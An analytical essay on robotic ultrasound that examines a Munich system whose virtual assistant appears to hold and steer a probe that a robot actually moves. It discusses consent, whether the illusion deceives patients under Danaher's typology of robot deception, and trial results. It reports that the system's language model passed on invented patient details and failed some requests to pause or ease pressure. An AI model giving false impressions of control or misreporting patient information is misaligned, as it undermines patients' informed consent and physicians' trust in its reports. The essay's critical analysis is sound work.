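# Virtual assistants that appear to control medical robots: honesty, consent and reassurance

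## Robots that examine awake patients, and who controls them

In robotic ultrasound, a robot arm moves the probe over the patient's body. The patient is awake throughout, sees the arm approach and feels it press on the skin. Designers worry that many people will dislike or refuse this, and some have tried to make the scan feel more human by adding a virtual assistant, a computer-generated human figure that talks with the patient. *Enhancing Patient Acceptance of Robotic Ultrasound through Conversational Virtual Agent* (Song, Pabst and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the Technical University of Munich in which the assistant also appears to hold and steer the probe, but the robot moves the probe and the virtual hand only follows it.

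Whether a clinic may create that impression depends on ethics and law, and also on what these robots do, how much of the work people still do, and what "control" means when a program, an operator and a patient share it.

### What a robot adds to an ultrasound scan

An ultrasound probe sends sound waves into the body, at a pitch too high for people to hear, and picks up the echoes from the tissues. A computer turns the echoes into a moving picture. Ultrasound uses no X-rays, the equipment is portable and fairly cheap, and the picture appears at once, so doctors use it to examine pregnancies, hearts, livers, thyroid glands, joints and much else.

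The quality of an ultrasound image depends heavily on who holds the probe. The probe has to touch the skin through a layer of gel, and small changes in angle or pressure can lose the view. *A Review and Perspective of Techniques for Autonomous Robotic Ultrasound Acquisitions* (Qin, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an examiner must find the right area, keep the probe moving at a suitable pressure and adjust the machine with the other hand, while using knowledge of anatomy to judge whether the image is good enough. Two examiners can reach different diagnoses of the same case. The repeated movements cause lasting injuries to examiners' muscles and joints, training is long and costly, and remote or poor regions have too few trained examiners.

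A robot arm can hold and move the probe. Many systems add a depth camera, which maps the surface of the body, and a force sensor, which lets the controller keep the pressure steady and within a safe limit. Developers hope for images that vary less between examiners, less strain on staff, and scans in places that have no specialist. Results so far are mixed and vary a good deal with how people run the robot.

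### Remote, supervised and autonomous scans

Qin and colleagues sort the systems into remote-controlled, semi-autonomous and autonomous ones. Their test, which is more useful than the labels, is whether a person or the machine checks and corrects the outcome of each part of the scan: finding the starting point, keeping contact and pressure, judging the picture, recognising that the scan is complete or has failed, and supervising the whole.

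When a robot is remote-controlled, a clinician at a distance does most of this. *Saskatchewan pioneers new telehealth technologies* (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2024) reports that clinics using such robots opened in three northern Indigenous communities in the Canadian province from 2018. According to the Canadian Medical Association, a sonographer (a specialist in performing ultrasound scans) in the city of Saskatoon moved a mock probe, and the robot arm beside the patient copied its turning, rocking and tilting. A radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images, supervised and stepped in when needed.

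*Teleultrasound in obstetrics*, a 2026 review of remote scanning in pregnancy, describes the benefits of robotic scanning as doubtful. In one of the studies it covers, robotic scans showed a particular structure in the fetal brain in only a third of cases, while conventional scans showed it in all of them. Transmission delays and longer scans were common complaints. Patients were still very satisfied, and a main reason was the shorter journey.

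A supervised robot carries out a plan that a person has approved. *A Robotic Ultrasound System for Automated Abdominal Aorta Screening* (Zheng, Geale and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at King's College London to look for dangerous bulges in the aorta, the body's main artery. The operator sees a three-dimensional model of the patient's abdomen, drags a rectangle over the area to scan and confirms how hard the probe should press. Software plans a path across the surface, and the arm follows it, correcting its position whenever the measured force drifts. Nobody handles the probe during the sweep, though a clinician supervises from the ultrasound console. Afterwards a program selects the best pictures and measures the artery. In ten healthy volunteers, the clinicians rated the pictures acceptable for diagnosis every time, and the automatic measurements differed from their own by 1.45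 millimetres on average. These results are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about how well the system would work on diseased arteries.

Zheng and colleagues place their robot at "Level 3", or conditional autonomy, on a scale where higher levels mean less human involvement. They place most earlier prototypes at Levels 1 and 2, where the machine controls the probe's position and contact while a person interprets the anatomy. The Munich robot follows a simpler plan. Before the scan, an operator moves the arm by hand to the start and end of the path, and the system records both points.

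An autonomous robot also has to find its own target. Qin and colleagues describe one that examines the thyroid gland. A camera locates the patient's neck, a program trained by trial and error searches for the gland, and another routine adjusts the angle of the probe until the picture improves. *Beyond hospital reach* (2025) describes a lightweight robot that staff strap to the abdomen. In a Beijing hospital, it found standard views of three large blood vessels by itself about as efficiently as experts did. Researchers scanned 11 people for each view.

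ARTHUR, a commercial robot made by the Danish company ROPCA, scans hands for arthritis. According to Innovation Origins' *Fully automated robot diagnoses arthritis*, the patient sits beside the robot and lays one hand on a touchscreen, and a voice gives instructions, including how to apply the gel. A camera finds the joints, and the robot's arm then scans 11 of them on each hand.

The word "autonomous" can suggest that no one else is involved. Imaging Technology News' *Danish Firm Receives FDA Clearance for Ultrasound Robot, AI Software* (2026) calls ARTHUR "fully autonomous" but also quotes the company as saying that the robot works under the supervision of a healthcare professional. According to DI Europe's *FDA Clears ROPCA's Automated Ultrasound Robot and AI Software*, the documents of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describe a device that trained professionals operate or supervise.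 Qin and colleagues make a distinction that reconciles these descriptions. A system can be mechanically autonomous, meaning that it moves safely without anyone steering it, and still lack the diagnostic autonomy that would allow doctors to rely on its judgement of the images.

The ultrasound robot ARTHUR seems to be an example of this. Ammitzbøll-Danielsen, Østergaard and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic performance and reliability of robotic ultrasonography and artificial intelligence-driven synovitis assessment*, compared it with a rheumatologist, a specialist in joint disease, on 29 patients and 20 healthy people. A nurse positioned the hands and handled the gel. On a scale of inflammation from 0 to 66, the robot and its image-reading software gave the healthy people a median score of 16.5 on the first scan, compared with 3 from the rheumatologist. The researchers judged the versions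 they tested not yet ready for daily practice. Frederiksen, Hammer and colleagues (2025), in *Automated ultrasound system ARTHUR V.2.0 with AI analysis DIANA V.2.0*, got better results from a later version of the robot, though they also wanted further refinement. It scanned 564 of 660 joints, and on one of the two signs of inflammation it agreed with the rheumatologist in 87.3% of cases about whether a joint was healthy or diseased.

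Some of these machines are in ordinary clinical use in 2026. Qin and colleagues name two remote-controlled systems, MGI and MELODY, as commercial products now in use. Clinicians have examined more than 300 patients with MELODY, which still needs a physician beside the patient to position it roughly. The University of Saskatchewan's *Virtual Healthcare and Remote Presence Robotics* page still lists remote robotic ultrasound as under investigation by the team. ARTHUR has carried the CE mark, which permits sale in Europe, since 2022, and ROPCA reports more than 5,400 scans in six European countries. The FDA cleared ARTHUR on 18 June 2026, according to the agency's database entry, *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). Sander, Ormeloh and colleagues (2025) used it to examine 500 patients in 12 weeks at the university hospital in Düsseldorf. They report in *Automated, Artificial Intelligence-supported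 Sonographic Examination of the Hands* that experienced examiners still have to evaluate and approve the results. The London and Munich robots remain research systems.

### Why it matters that the patient is awake

People have accepted robots in operating theatres for years, but Eilers, van Kemenade and colleagues (2023) explain in *On the importance of patient acceptance for medical robotic imaging* why robotic scans, though painless, raise a different problem. A surgical patient is usually under anaesthesia and never deals with the robot, so acceptance depends on trust, before the operation, in how such operations generally turn out. During a robotic scan, the patient has to accept each movement as it happens.

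An awake patient who tenses up or pulls away can break the contact that the image depends on, and one who finds the experience unpleasant may not come back. Awake patients can also ask questions, object and change their minds. Eilers and colleagues designed their neck-scanning system with this in mind. The system asks aloud whether the robot may approach, the arm moves in only after the person agrees, and the person can halt it at once with an emergency stop.

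It is less clear how reluctant patients are. Black and Salcudean (2025), in *Robotic versus Human Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound*, state that patients find a robot harder to accept than a human operator. Yet in Düsseldorf, where ARTHUR scanned patients without a virtual human present, 92% said they were very satisfied with it and 99.7% were willing to have a follow-up scan. These were hand scans, which are probably less alarming than a probe at the throat, and people who would have refused a robot may not have been counted. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that patients will tolerate a robot only if a virtual human appears to control it.

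### Four senses of control

In an ordinary scan, the sonographer moves the probe, decides where it goes, can lift it off at any moment and is accountable for the images. We can say that the sonographer is in control without specifying which of these we mean. With a robot, these roles can be divided, so we need to specify which kind of control we mean.

Moving the instrument means physically pushing the probe, whether by hand or by motor. Deciding what it does means choosing the organ, path and pressure. Being able to stop it requires a way to halt the motion in time, such as a button within reach. Answering for the result means having to justify the scan, correct any mistake and deal with any complaint. Motors can move the probe, and software can make some of the decisions and halt the arm when the force exceeds a limit, but only people and institutions can answer for the result.

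Suppose a robot scans a patient's neck, using a motorised arm to move the probe. A sonographer across the room has chosen the area and the pressure, the patient holds the stop button, and a radiologist in another building signs the report and is responsible for it. If the patient asked "Who is controlling this?", the robot, the sonographer, the patient and the radiologist could each be a true answer, in a different sense of "controlling".

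Even when a person holds the ultrasound probe, someone else may be directing it. Black and Salcudean tested what they call human teleoperation, in which a novice wears a headset that displays a virtual probe. A distant expert moves the virtual probe, and the novice keeps the real one lined up with it. In their experiment, with 15 volunteers and a training block that imitates tissue, the scans took 229 seconds on average, compared with 225 with a remote-controlled robot, and the pressure was steadier. The novices could not see the ultrasound picture, and Black and Salcudean describe them as acting "simply as position-controlled robots". A patient scanned this way would be mistaken to think that the person moving the probe was also choosing where it went.

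Apparent control refers to who or what seems to the patient to be moving the instrument. Whoever or whatever starts the instrument, steers it and can stop it has actual control.

### Lying, misleading, withholding and consent

To lie is to say something one believes to be false in order to make someone else believe it, though philosophers dispute the details, including whether a liar must intend to deceive. Misleading without lying means causing a false belief in another way, such as through a true but selective remark, a gesture or a picture. Withholding means keeping back a fact one knows, and it starts to become misleading when the other person will predictably assume something false instead.

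An operator standing beside a scanning robot could lie to the patient, mislead them or withhold information. If the patient asks "Are you moving it?" and the operator says "Yes" when they aren't, they are lying. An operator who rests a hand on the robot's arm as it moves and says "I'm right here with you" has said nothing untrue, but the patient may well conclude that the hand is steering it. An operator who never mentions how the arm finds its way is withholding information, and whether that is wrong depends on whether the patient was owed it.

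Informed consent is the main reason a patient might be owed the truth about who controls the robot. It requires that a patient who can make the decision understands what the procedure involves, its risks and the alternatives, and agrees freely, with the right to change their mind. The patient must also be told every material fact, meaning one that a reasonable patient, or this particular patient, would consider important in deciding whether to agree.

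May a clinic give an awake patient the impression that a human, or a human-like assistant, is guiding the robot when a motor is moving the probe along a path that software or an operator has set? That impression might be only about who is moving the probe, or also about who is making the decisions, who would notice pain and stop, and who is responsible for the images. The patient could be right about some of these and wrong about others.

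## The Munich ultrasound system and its user studies

The Munich group first tried to make its robot acceptable by having it talk, without any human figure. In 2024 the group still planned to explain the machine. According to the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2024), an examination would begin with an animation of the steps and the robot's movements. The arm would also offer the patient a symbolic high five, to show that it could react to people. In the system that Song and colleagues presented in February 2025, the patient instead puts on a headset and sees a woman in a doctor's coat, who answers questions and appears to carry out the scan.

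### How the virtual hand follows the robot

The patient sits with one arm on a table, and a robot arm moves the probe along it. Between the start and end points that the operator has recorded, the controller behaves as if a spring tied the probe to its planned position. The further the probe strays, the harder the motors pull it back. The rule is:

τ = Jᵀ (F + Ke + Dė + Më)

In this formula, e is the difference between the probe's actual and intended position and angle, ė is how fast that difference is changing, and ë is how fast ė is changing. K is the stiffness of the imaginary spring, D damps the motion so that the arm does not bounce, and M accounts for inertia. F is the force with which the probe should press on the skin. Jᵀ converts these terms into τ, the turning force that each motor in the arm must supply.

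In the trial, F was 8 newtons, roughly the weight of 800 grams. The stiffness was 500 newtons per metre, so a displacement of one centimetre produced a pull of 5 newtons. This is gentle enough that an arm meeting an unexpected obstacle slides past it with less force, or stops. The patient's physical safety depends on this rule, which does not involve the virtual assistant.

While the arm moves, its controller streams messages to a second program, which draws the scene in the headset. That program needs the real robot's position in the patient's view. Before the participants arrived, the researchers used a handheld controller to mark several predefined points on the robot. Software then calculated the rotation and shift that best aligned the same points on a virtual model of the robot with the marked ones. The program could then place virtual objects on or beside the real probe.

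Animators often use a technique called inverse kinematics, in which they choose where a figure's hand should be and software calculates believable angles for the wrist, elbow and shoulder. In the Munich system, the probe's position determines the hand's. When the robot brings the probe within the virtual assistant's reach, her hand extends, closes around it and stays with it. The robot moves first, the headset receives its new position, and the program then redraws the hand to match, but the patient sees a woman guiding the probe. The probe would follow the same path if she were removed from the display.

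Participants could tell the assistant when to begin, and the program passed that command to the robot. The assistant relayed only this decision and had no effect on the robot's path or pressure.

### The voice, the coat and the three displays

When a patient speaks, a speech-recognition program turns the words into text. A language model, a program that composes text in reply to text, writes an answer following instructions the researchers prepared. A third program reads the answer aloud. Song and colleagues chose a very small language model, Microsoft's Phi-3, so that it could run quickly on an ordinary computer in the room. The three steps together still took about 1.9 seconds, and some participants were unsure whether the assistant had heard them. The figure also blinks, breathes, moves her lips in time with the words and turns her head towards a patient who is speaking.

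The researchers gave the figure a doctor's coat to make it look professional and comforting, citing earlier work in which human looks and professional clothing encouraged trust in therapy with an avatar. A coat also suggests medical training, which the language model lacks. Song and colleagues themselves write that the model would need more specific training data to give "more professional and accurate answers". Whether or not the coat misleads anyone, it invites more confidence in the answers than the software justifies.

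The three displays differ in how much of the real scene they leave visible. In augmented reality, the patient sees the real room and robot, with the assistant sitting alongside and her hand on the probe. Song and colleagues use the phrase "comforting illusion" about this display, although its illusion is the easiest of the three to see through because the metal arm is in full view.

Augmented virtuality replaces the patient's view of the room with a three-dimensional copy that leaves out the robot. The researchers made the copy by scanning the real room with a phone. A window in this virtual room shows the patient's real arm. As the robot approaches, the patient sees a virtual probe coming closer, and at the edge of the window the real probe takes its place. The headset's software could not draw virtual objects inside the window, so the assistant's hand disappeared where the scan was happening.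 Some participants found this confusing.

In virtual reality there is no window. The patient sees a virtual copy of their own body and a virtual probe that moves across it in time with the pressure they feel on their skin, so touch seems to confirm what they see. The patient cannot see the robot, and Song and colleagues write that this strengthens the illusion that the assistant is "in full control of the procedure". The weak point was the patient's virtual arm, which did not always line up with the real arm because the system estimated its position from the patient's head and hand alone.

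### The trial and its results

Fourteen volunteers took part, five women and nine men, aged 23 to 64 with an average age of just under 32. In a session of 30 to 40 minutes, each had four scans in random order, one with the robot alone and one with each display. After every scan they filled in questionnaires on trust, ease of use and mental workload, and at the end they ranked the four versions. The trust score is the average of a person's answers, from 1 to 5, to a set of statements about the robot.

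| Version | What the patient sees of the robot | The assistant's hand | Average trust score (standard deviation) | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | Everything | None | 3.12 (0.62) | 0 | 5 |
| Augmented reality | Everything | On the real probe | 4.33 (0.42) | 10 | 0 |
| Augmented virtuality | Only the probe, inside the window | Hidden inside the window | 4.29 (0.38) | 3 | 0 |
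| Virtual reality | Nothing | On a virtual probe | 4.06 (0.68) | 1 | 9 |

The rankings in the table are numbers of people, worked out from the percentages that Song and colleagues report.

All three displays scored reliably higher on trust than the robot alone. A Friedman test, which compares each person's scores across conditions, gave a probability of about six in a million that differences this consistent would arise by chance. In follow-up comparisons with the robot alone, the p-values were 0.0003 for augmented reality, 0.0004 for augmented virtuality and 0.012 for virtual reality. The effects were very large for studies of this kind. For the first two displays, the gap was more than twice the typical spread between people. Song and colleagues report no significant difference in trust among the three displays, so their ranking may be due to chance.

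The other questionnaires gave weaker results. Only augmented reality was significantly easier to use than the robot alone (p = 0.037). The overall test for workload was significant, but no display differed significantly from any other or from the robot alone. Song and colleagues write that two of the displays reduced workload, but this was only a tendency.

Virtual reality, the most complete version of the illusion, scored almost a point higher on trust than the robot alone, yet nine of the 14 participants ranked it last, below even the robot alone. A higher trust score therefore does not show that people would choose a system, and the designers' aim was to make patients more willing to be scanned. The misaligned virtual arm probably explains part of the low ranking, since participants who noticed it were unsure whether the scan had succeeded. Song and colleagues advise caution about the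 virtual-reality results because of this misalignment.

Participants' comments suggest another part of the explanation. Several people with robotics experience were uncomfortable when they could not see the robot, because they worried that it might malfunction. One participant without that experience liked being cut off from it, saying that the scene felt like "an animated world" and that "before you realize it, the procedure is done". Six of the 14 described themselves as very familiar with robotic procedures or as experts, so the share who wanted to watch the robot was probably far higher than it would be among ordinary patients. It is hard to guess how many of those patients would want to see it.

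### What raised the trust score

Several participants partly attributed their trust to the hand, saying that seeing the assistant take control of the probe "made me trust the system more". This is the best evidence in the trial that the impression of control has an effect by itself, and it deserves some weight because participants brought it up when asked for general feedback. But people are not always good judges of what changed their minds, and the trial's design provides no way to check their explanation.

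The robot-alone version lacked the assistant's hand on the probe, but it also lacked the conversation, the explanations, the spoken command to begin, the human figure and the immersive display. Any of these could account for the gain of 1.2 points. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the assistant from the effect of how the headset showed the probe, and that they did not separately measure how people felt about wearing the headset. To test the effect of the hand, they would have needed two versions with the same woman, voice and room, one with her hand on the probe and one with her hands in her lap.

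Augmented virtuality comes closest to such a test, though unintentionally. In that version the hand disappeared on contact, and the average trust score was only 0.04 points lower than in augmented reality. Participants did say they felt less confident when they couldn't see the assistant hold the probe. The two versions also differed in whether the robot was visible, which might have hidden an effect of the hand. Even so, if the hand had been the main source of trust, its disappearance should have lowered the score more.

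The group's earlier study gives a stronger reason to doubt that the human figure was necessary. In 2023, Eilers and colleagues had 20 people try two versions of their neck-scanning robot, neither of which used a headset or a virtual human. In one version, the arm simply approached. In the other, the robot introduced itself, asked whether the person had had a thyroid scan before and waited for the answer. It then offered a contactless high five and asked permission to approach. The average trust score was 3.61 for the silent robot and 4.43 for the talking one, and 19 of the 20 participants gave the talking robot the higher score. Participants also valued the conversation more than the high five.

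The two studies differ too much for a comparison of their results to show how much the virtual woman added. Talking added 0.82 points in 2023, and the whole package with a virtual woman added up to 1.21 in 2025, a difference of about 0.4. The scores for the silent robots alone differed by more than that, about half a point. The participants in 2023 were medical and computer science researchers aged 20 to 33, most of whom had little experience with robots. The robot approached the neck, a more sensitive place than the forearm, but kept a safety margin of two centimetres, whereas the later robot pressed on the skin. The 2023 study does support the narrower claim that a robot that talks, explains itself and asks permission can receive a high trust score without anyone appearing to hold the probe.

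Researchers in Beijing have separated some of these elements, though for massage and not for medical scans. Bao, Weng and colleagues, in *Relaxmr*, compared a real robot arm, a virtual robot arm and a virtual massage therapist whose movements matched the robot's. The virtual arm helps distinguish the effect of the headset from that of the human figure. Bao, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing User Experience in Robotic Massage Therapy through Mixed Reality*, also separated the figure from the conversation. Thirteen people tried a virtual arm, a virtual human who did not interact with them and one who did, and it was the interactive human that significantly improved their experience. This fits the Munich evidence that conversation accounts for much of the effect. Neither design shows what would happen if a virtual therapist talked to people but did not appear to touch them.

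### How the questionnaire measures trust

Both Munich studies used the same questionnaire, which Eilers and colleagues adapted from a longer one about trust between people and robots. Participants rate how far they agree with 16 statements, such as that the robot is reliable, friendly or predictable. Agreement raises the trust score, except on three negative statements, such as "The robot malfunctions", where agreement lowers it.

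Three of the 16 statements are about whether the robot communicates clearly, provides appropriate information and communicates with people. A silent robot can hardly score well on these, however much a patient trusts it. If talking raised only these three answers, by two points each, the trust score would rise by almost 0.4. In the 2023 study, they were among the five statements that improved most. The other two were about friendliness and predictability, so the robot's ability to speak does not fully explain the gain. Still, part of what both studies report as trust simply reflects whether the robot talked.

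Agreement with the seventh statement, "The robot is autonomous", also counts towards trust. This is awkward because the system is designed to make the robot look as if someone were guiding it. A participant who correctly believes that no one is guiding the robot, and strongly agrees, scores five. A participant whom the illusion has completely convinced should strongly disagree and score one, which would lower that person's overall trust score by a quarter of a point.

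In 2023, participants rated the talking robot as slightly less autonomous than the silent one, even though there was no human figure to credit instead. Conversation alone may make a machine seem less self-directed, perhaps because the robot waits for a person's permission. Song and colleagues report only the overall averages for the 2025 trial. Separate results for the seventh statement would have been useful, because they are the trial's closest measure of who or what seemed to be in control.

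### What the participants believed about the hand

Nobody asked the participants who they thought was moving the probe, so the trial cannot show whether the illusion gave them a false belief or only looked pleasant.

Probably few of them, if any, were fooled about the motor. They had agreed to take part in a study of robotic ultrasound and had sat beside the robot while the operator set its path by hand. In augmented reality, the robot stayed in view throughout. If the hand made these people trust the system more, it probably did so even though they knew it was not real. A patient at a clinic who put on the headset before seeing the robot would be in a different position, and the trial provides little evidence about such patients.

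Song and colleagues suggest that the hand's gesture gave participants the impression that the assistant was aware of the procedure, which made the system seem more intelligent and responsive. This explanation does not require participants to have believed that the hand was steering the probe. The impression was partly correct, because the program did receive the probe's position and the stage of the scan. But it had no comparable information about what the patient was feeling unless the patient spoke. A participant could therefore know that a motor was moving the probe and still overestimate how closely the assistant was paying attention to them. That mistake might matter more for the patient's safety than believing that the hand moved the probe.

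### The stress recordings and the publicity

Reducing stress is an obvious justification for the illusion, and the trial measured stress. Chest sensors recorded each participant's heartbeat, and the researchers calculated how much the interval between beats varied from one beat to the next. Less variation generally indicates more stress. The researchers compared the variation during the scan with the variation during a resting phase, when the robot stood still and participants could chat with the assistant.

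Song and colleagues found no significant differences. Variation fell slightly during the scan in every version, but the p-values ranged from 0.55 to 0.97, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. Comparing the four versions gave p = 0.92 at rest and p = 0.33 during the scan. They suggest that the displays may change how people perceive the scan without changing their bodies' response, and that a larger group might reveal an effect.

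A larger group might indeed do so, since a trial with only 14 people could easily have missed a modest benefit. The statistical test for comparing the versions also treats the four sets of recordings as if they came from different people, which wastes the advantage of having measured everyone four times. The recordings therefore neither support nor refute the claim that the assistant calms patients.

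The paper is not consistent about this. After reporting the tests, Song and colleagues note that variation was highest in virtual reality, but in the conclusion they state that virtual reality "reduced physiological stress". The university's record of the paper shows that it appeared in a journal in May 2025. A later TUM press release, *Autonomous ultrasound systems*, went further. It quotes the head of the group, Nassir Navab, as saying that the approach "has been proven to reduce stress among users of autonomous systems", and it states that all three displays "proved significantly less stressful" than the robot alone. The release describes the heartbeat recordings and gives the paper as its source, but the paper contains no such result.

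A short notice from the university's robotics institute repeats the claim. According to TUM, the avatar "measurably reduces patients' stress levels". On 22 September, the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), a research centre to which Navab belongs, published nearly the same text as the press release under the title *Avatar’s Presence Inspires Trust* (2025). The page was still online in late November 2026.

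The press release also calls the 14 volunteers patients. It describes the avatar as holding the probe and guiding it to the arm, but does not mention that the hand is an animation that follows the robot. Readers who know the system only from TUM would think that the avatar controls the robot, as the display was designed to suggest.

The trial found higher trust scores, better usability for one display and a clear preference for augmented reality. These are benefits of the system as a whole, not of the illusion specifically, and the stress measurements showed no further benefit. A hospital deciding whether to use such a display might wrongly conclude from the publicity that the illusion has a proven medical benefit to weigh against any concern about honesty.

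The earlier study does not fill the gap. Eilers and colleagues found that heart rates fell below the resting level in both versions, by an average of 1.8 beats per minute with the silent robot and 3.1 with the talking one. The researchers describe this as marginal support for their questionnaire results. The drop as the silent robot approached also suggests that it did not alarm these volunteers much. If the same is true of many patients, there may be little stress for a virtual assistant to remove.

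### A later system in which the assistant passes on commands

In July 2025 the group presented a system that adds a physician and gives the assistant a real function (Song, Li and colleagues, *Intelligent Virtual Sonographer (IVS)*, 2025). The physician and the patient each talk to a virtual assistant, and each assistant runs on a separate copy of the same language model. The researchers instructed one copy to speak professionally to the physician and the other to speak with empathy to the patient. The two copies exchange messages, so when the physician asks about the patient's medical history, the patient's assistant asks the patient and sends back the answer.

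The robot also does more of its own planning than the February robot did. A depth camera on the robot's arm photographs the patient's forearm. Software finds the skin and the wrist, draws a line along the middle of the forearm and calculates how to tilt the probe at each point to keep it perpendicular to the skin. The physician sees the proposed path in the headset and starts the scan by voice. The language model converts spoken instructions into commands for the robot to scan, pause, resume, press harder or press more gently. Patients can ask for a pause or less pressure, and the assistant tells them what the robot is doing.

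In this version, a request made to the virtual assistant can change what the probe does, whereas before she only followed the robot. A physician supervises. The graphics software still animates her hand's grasping movement, and the robot's motors still move the probe. A patient would now be right to believe that the assistant can influence the scan, but wrong to believe that her hand moves the probe or that she, rather than the physician, is in charge.

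The trial had 14 participants, seven doctors and seven biomedical engineers, who all played the physician. The researchers played the patients, using invented names, ages and medical histories. The system correctly carried out 92.86% of the physicians' requests and 85.71% of the patients' requests. It also correctly passed on 90.48% of the information about patients. In some of the failures, the language model gave the physician details of example patients from its instructions.

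The failure rate for patients' requests is the most troubling number in the Munich studies, because those requests were to pause the scan or press less hard. One peer reviewer, whose comments appear online beside the paper by Song and colleagues, called the accuracy "worryingly low" and said such failures could seriously harm a patient. Another reviewer asked why the physician could not listen to the patient directly, which would avoid invented information and let the physician hear fear or hesitation in the patient's voice. This reviewer still recommended rejection after reading the researchers' reply.

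In that reply, the researchers described the system as a first step that would improve along with language models, and said that an assistant could translate between a patient and a physician who shared no language. They said they had not recruited real patients because the prototype did not require them and recruiting them would have needed further ethical approval. In the published paper, they acknowledge that invented information is a risk and suggest that physicians should have a way to check it.

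The true failure rate with patients could be higher or lower. For information about patients, the reply reports four errors among 42 items, three from each of 14 sessions. It gives no such count for the requests, so the figure of one in seven may rest on very few cases. The people making the requests also knew the system well. A patient who is in pain, speaks indistinctly or phrases a request in an unexpected way would probably be harder for the software to understand. But language models have improved a great deal since the one in this prototype, and a current model might make fewer mistakes.

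The failures also matter because the assistant appears to control the probe. A patient who says "that hurts" to a virtual woman whose hand is on the probe will expect her to ease off at once, as a human sonographer would. If the system doesn't act on the request, the patient may lose time repeating it instead of reaching for a stop button, which works without the system having to understand speech. Song and colleagues did not test this, and could hardly have done so, because their patients had built the system.

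### Follow-up work in 2026

The group's more recent work has focused on physicians and the robot. In *The Impact of Multisensory Feedback on Supporting Physicians in Robotic Ultrasound Interaction*, Song, Matinfar and colleagues (2026) tested ways of letting a physician see and hear how hard the robot is pressing. Thirty people, three of them practising clinicians, tried the system in a simulation. Adding sound to a visual display lowered their mental workload, but the visual display alone was better for keeping track of the force. The researchers describe the results as exploratory and not as evidence that the system works in the clinic.

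Another Munich project, *From Scanning Guidelines to Action* (2026), uses a language model to read guidelines for ultrasound scans and direct the robot accordingly. This shifts more decisions about a scan from people to software. Neither project includes a test of how patients respond to the virtual hand or a question about who they think is moving the probe.

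## Whether the virtual assistant deceives the patient

Nobody asked the Munich volunteers what they believed about the virtual hand, so a discussion of deception has to start from the beliefs the display might produce. There are at least five, and a patient could hold some without the others. The table compares these beliefs with the facts for the three displays tested in the February 2025 trial and for the July 2025 system, in which the assistant passes on commands and requests.

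| What a patient might believe | Cue | Augmented reality | Augmented virtuality | Virtual reality | July 2025 system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A living person operates the figure | She talks, blinks and turns towards the patient | False | False | False | False, though she passes on messages from a real physician |
| The figure moves the probe | Her hand closes around the probe and travels with it | False; the robot arm is in view | False; the hand disappears inside the window | False, and nothing in view contradicts it | False of her hand, but a request to her can pause the scan or reduce the pressure |
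| No robot is present | The display leaves the robot out | False, and obviously so | False; only the probe is visible | False; no part of the robot is visible | False; she tells the patient what the robot is doing |
| Someone competent is watching and can stop the scan | She seems attentive and answers questions | True only if staff are watching; the patient can look around and check | True only if staff are watching; the patient cannot see them | True only if staff are watching; the patient cannot see them | True of the physician; the assistant passes on requests to pause, but not reliably |
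| The figure is a clinician | Her doctor's coat; in July, the name "virtual sonographer" | False | False | False | False, though a physician is in charge |

A patient wearing a headset knows that the woman is computer graphics, but may easily believe that a real sonographer elsewhere is speaking through her and moving her hand, as a player controls a character in a game. That would be a sensible guess, because some clinics already use remote-controlled ultrasound robots. If the guess were right, a clinician would be guiding the probe, watching the scan and able to stop it, yet the patient could see exactly the same picture. Whether the picture deceives the patient therefore depends on who or what controls the robot and on what the patient takes the picture to mean.

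A single example helps compare what philosophers and robotics researchers say about this. A patient who has never seen the robot comes for a forearm scan with the augmented-reality display, and an operator watches throughout. In one version, a nurse fits the headset and starts the scan without describing the system. In the other, the nurse first explains that the virtual woman is a program, that motors move the probe along a path the operator has set, that the virtual hand only follows the probe, and that the operator can stop the scan.

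### Danaher's definition and his three kinds of deception

In *Robot Betrayal*, the ethicist John Danaher sets three conditions for deception by a robot. First, the robot uses a signal, which may be speech, behaviour or appearance. Second, the signal breaks the expectations people usually attach to it, most often because it is false or misleading. Third, breaking those expectations serves a further end, either the robot's own or that of a third party such as its manufacturer. Danaher adapted the definition from Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, who had considered only what robots say. His broader version matters here because the assistant's gestures can make it seem to be guiding the probe even if it never claims to be.

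When a hand grips an instrument and moves with it, people usually expect the hand to be moving the instrument. The virtual hand violates that expectation because it does not move the instrument. The further end is to get patients to accept the robot, an aim that Song and colleagues state in the title of their paper. A kind purpose still counts as a further end, since Danaher accepts that some deception benefits the person deceived. The hand therefore meets all three conditions if the patient has had no explanation.

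If the nurse has explained the system, whether the assistant deceives the patient depends on whose expectations count. Isaac and Bridewell judge a remark by the rules of the conversation it belongs to. Someone who is asked about a friend's poem and replies "you must have put a lot of work into it" is dodging the question but following the rules of politeness. By the same reasoning, the nurse's explanation sets a new rule about what the hand means, and the hand follows that rule. But Danaher's definition refers to the expectations "we usually associate" with a signal, which could mean what people in general expect of a hand. On that reading, the hand would still be deceptive even though this patient knows how the system works.

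Danaher then sorts deception by what the signal is about. External state deception concerns the world outside the robot, as when a diagnostic robot misleads patients about their health to persuade them to accept unnecessary treatment. In superficial state deception, the robot appears to have an ability or inner state that it lacks. In hidden state deception, it conceals one that it has. His example is a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera keeps recording.

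The Munich system is hard to classify because its robot arm and the virtual figure shown in a headset could count as one machine or two. If the figure is the deceiver, this is superficial state deception, because she seems able to steer the arm but can't. If the arm is the deceiver, it is hidden state deception, because her hand conceals the arm's ability to move without guidance. It could even be called external state deception, since the figure gives a false impression of what is moving the arm, an object outside her.

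The classification matters because Danaher judges the three kinds differently. He holds external state deception to the same rules as deception by people, regards hidden state deception as the most serious kind, and thinks that superficial state deception is usually not deception. The same animated hand could therefore be harmless or a betrayal, depending on what one counts as part of the machine, so his reasons are a better guide than his labels.

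### Can behaviour show who is moving the probe?

Danaher's tolerance of superficial signals rests on a theory he calls ethical behaviourism. People know their own feelings directly, but everyone else has to judge those feelings from behaviour. He argues that evidence about a person's body should not override evidence from how they behave. Some people lack much of the usual brain tissue and still behave much like anyone else, and it would be strange to dismiss their affection as fake because of a brain scan. He concludes that if behaviour is our best evidence about other people, it is also our best evidence about robots. A robot that behaves in every respect as if it cares about someone therefore gives that person good grounds to treat the care as real. Danaher's claim is about evidence, and he leaves open what feelings are.

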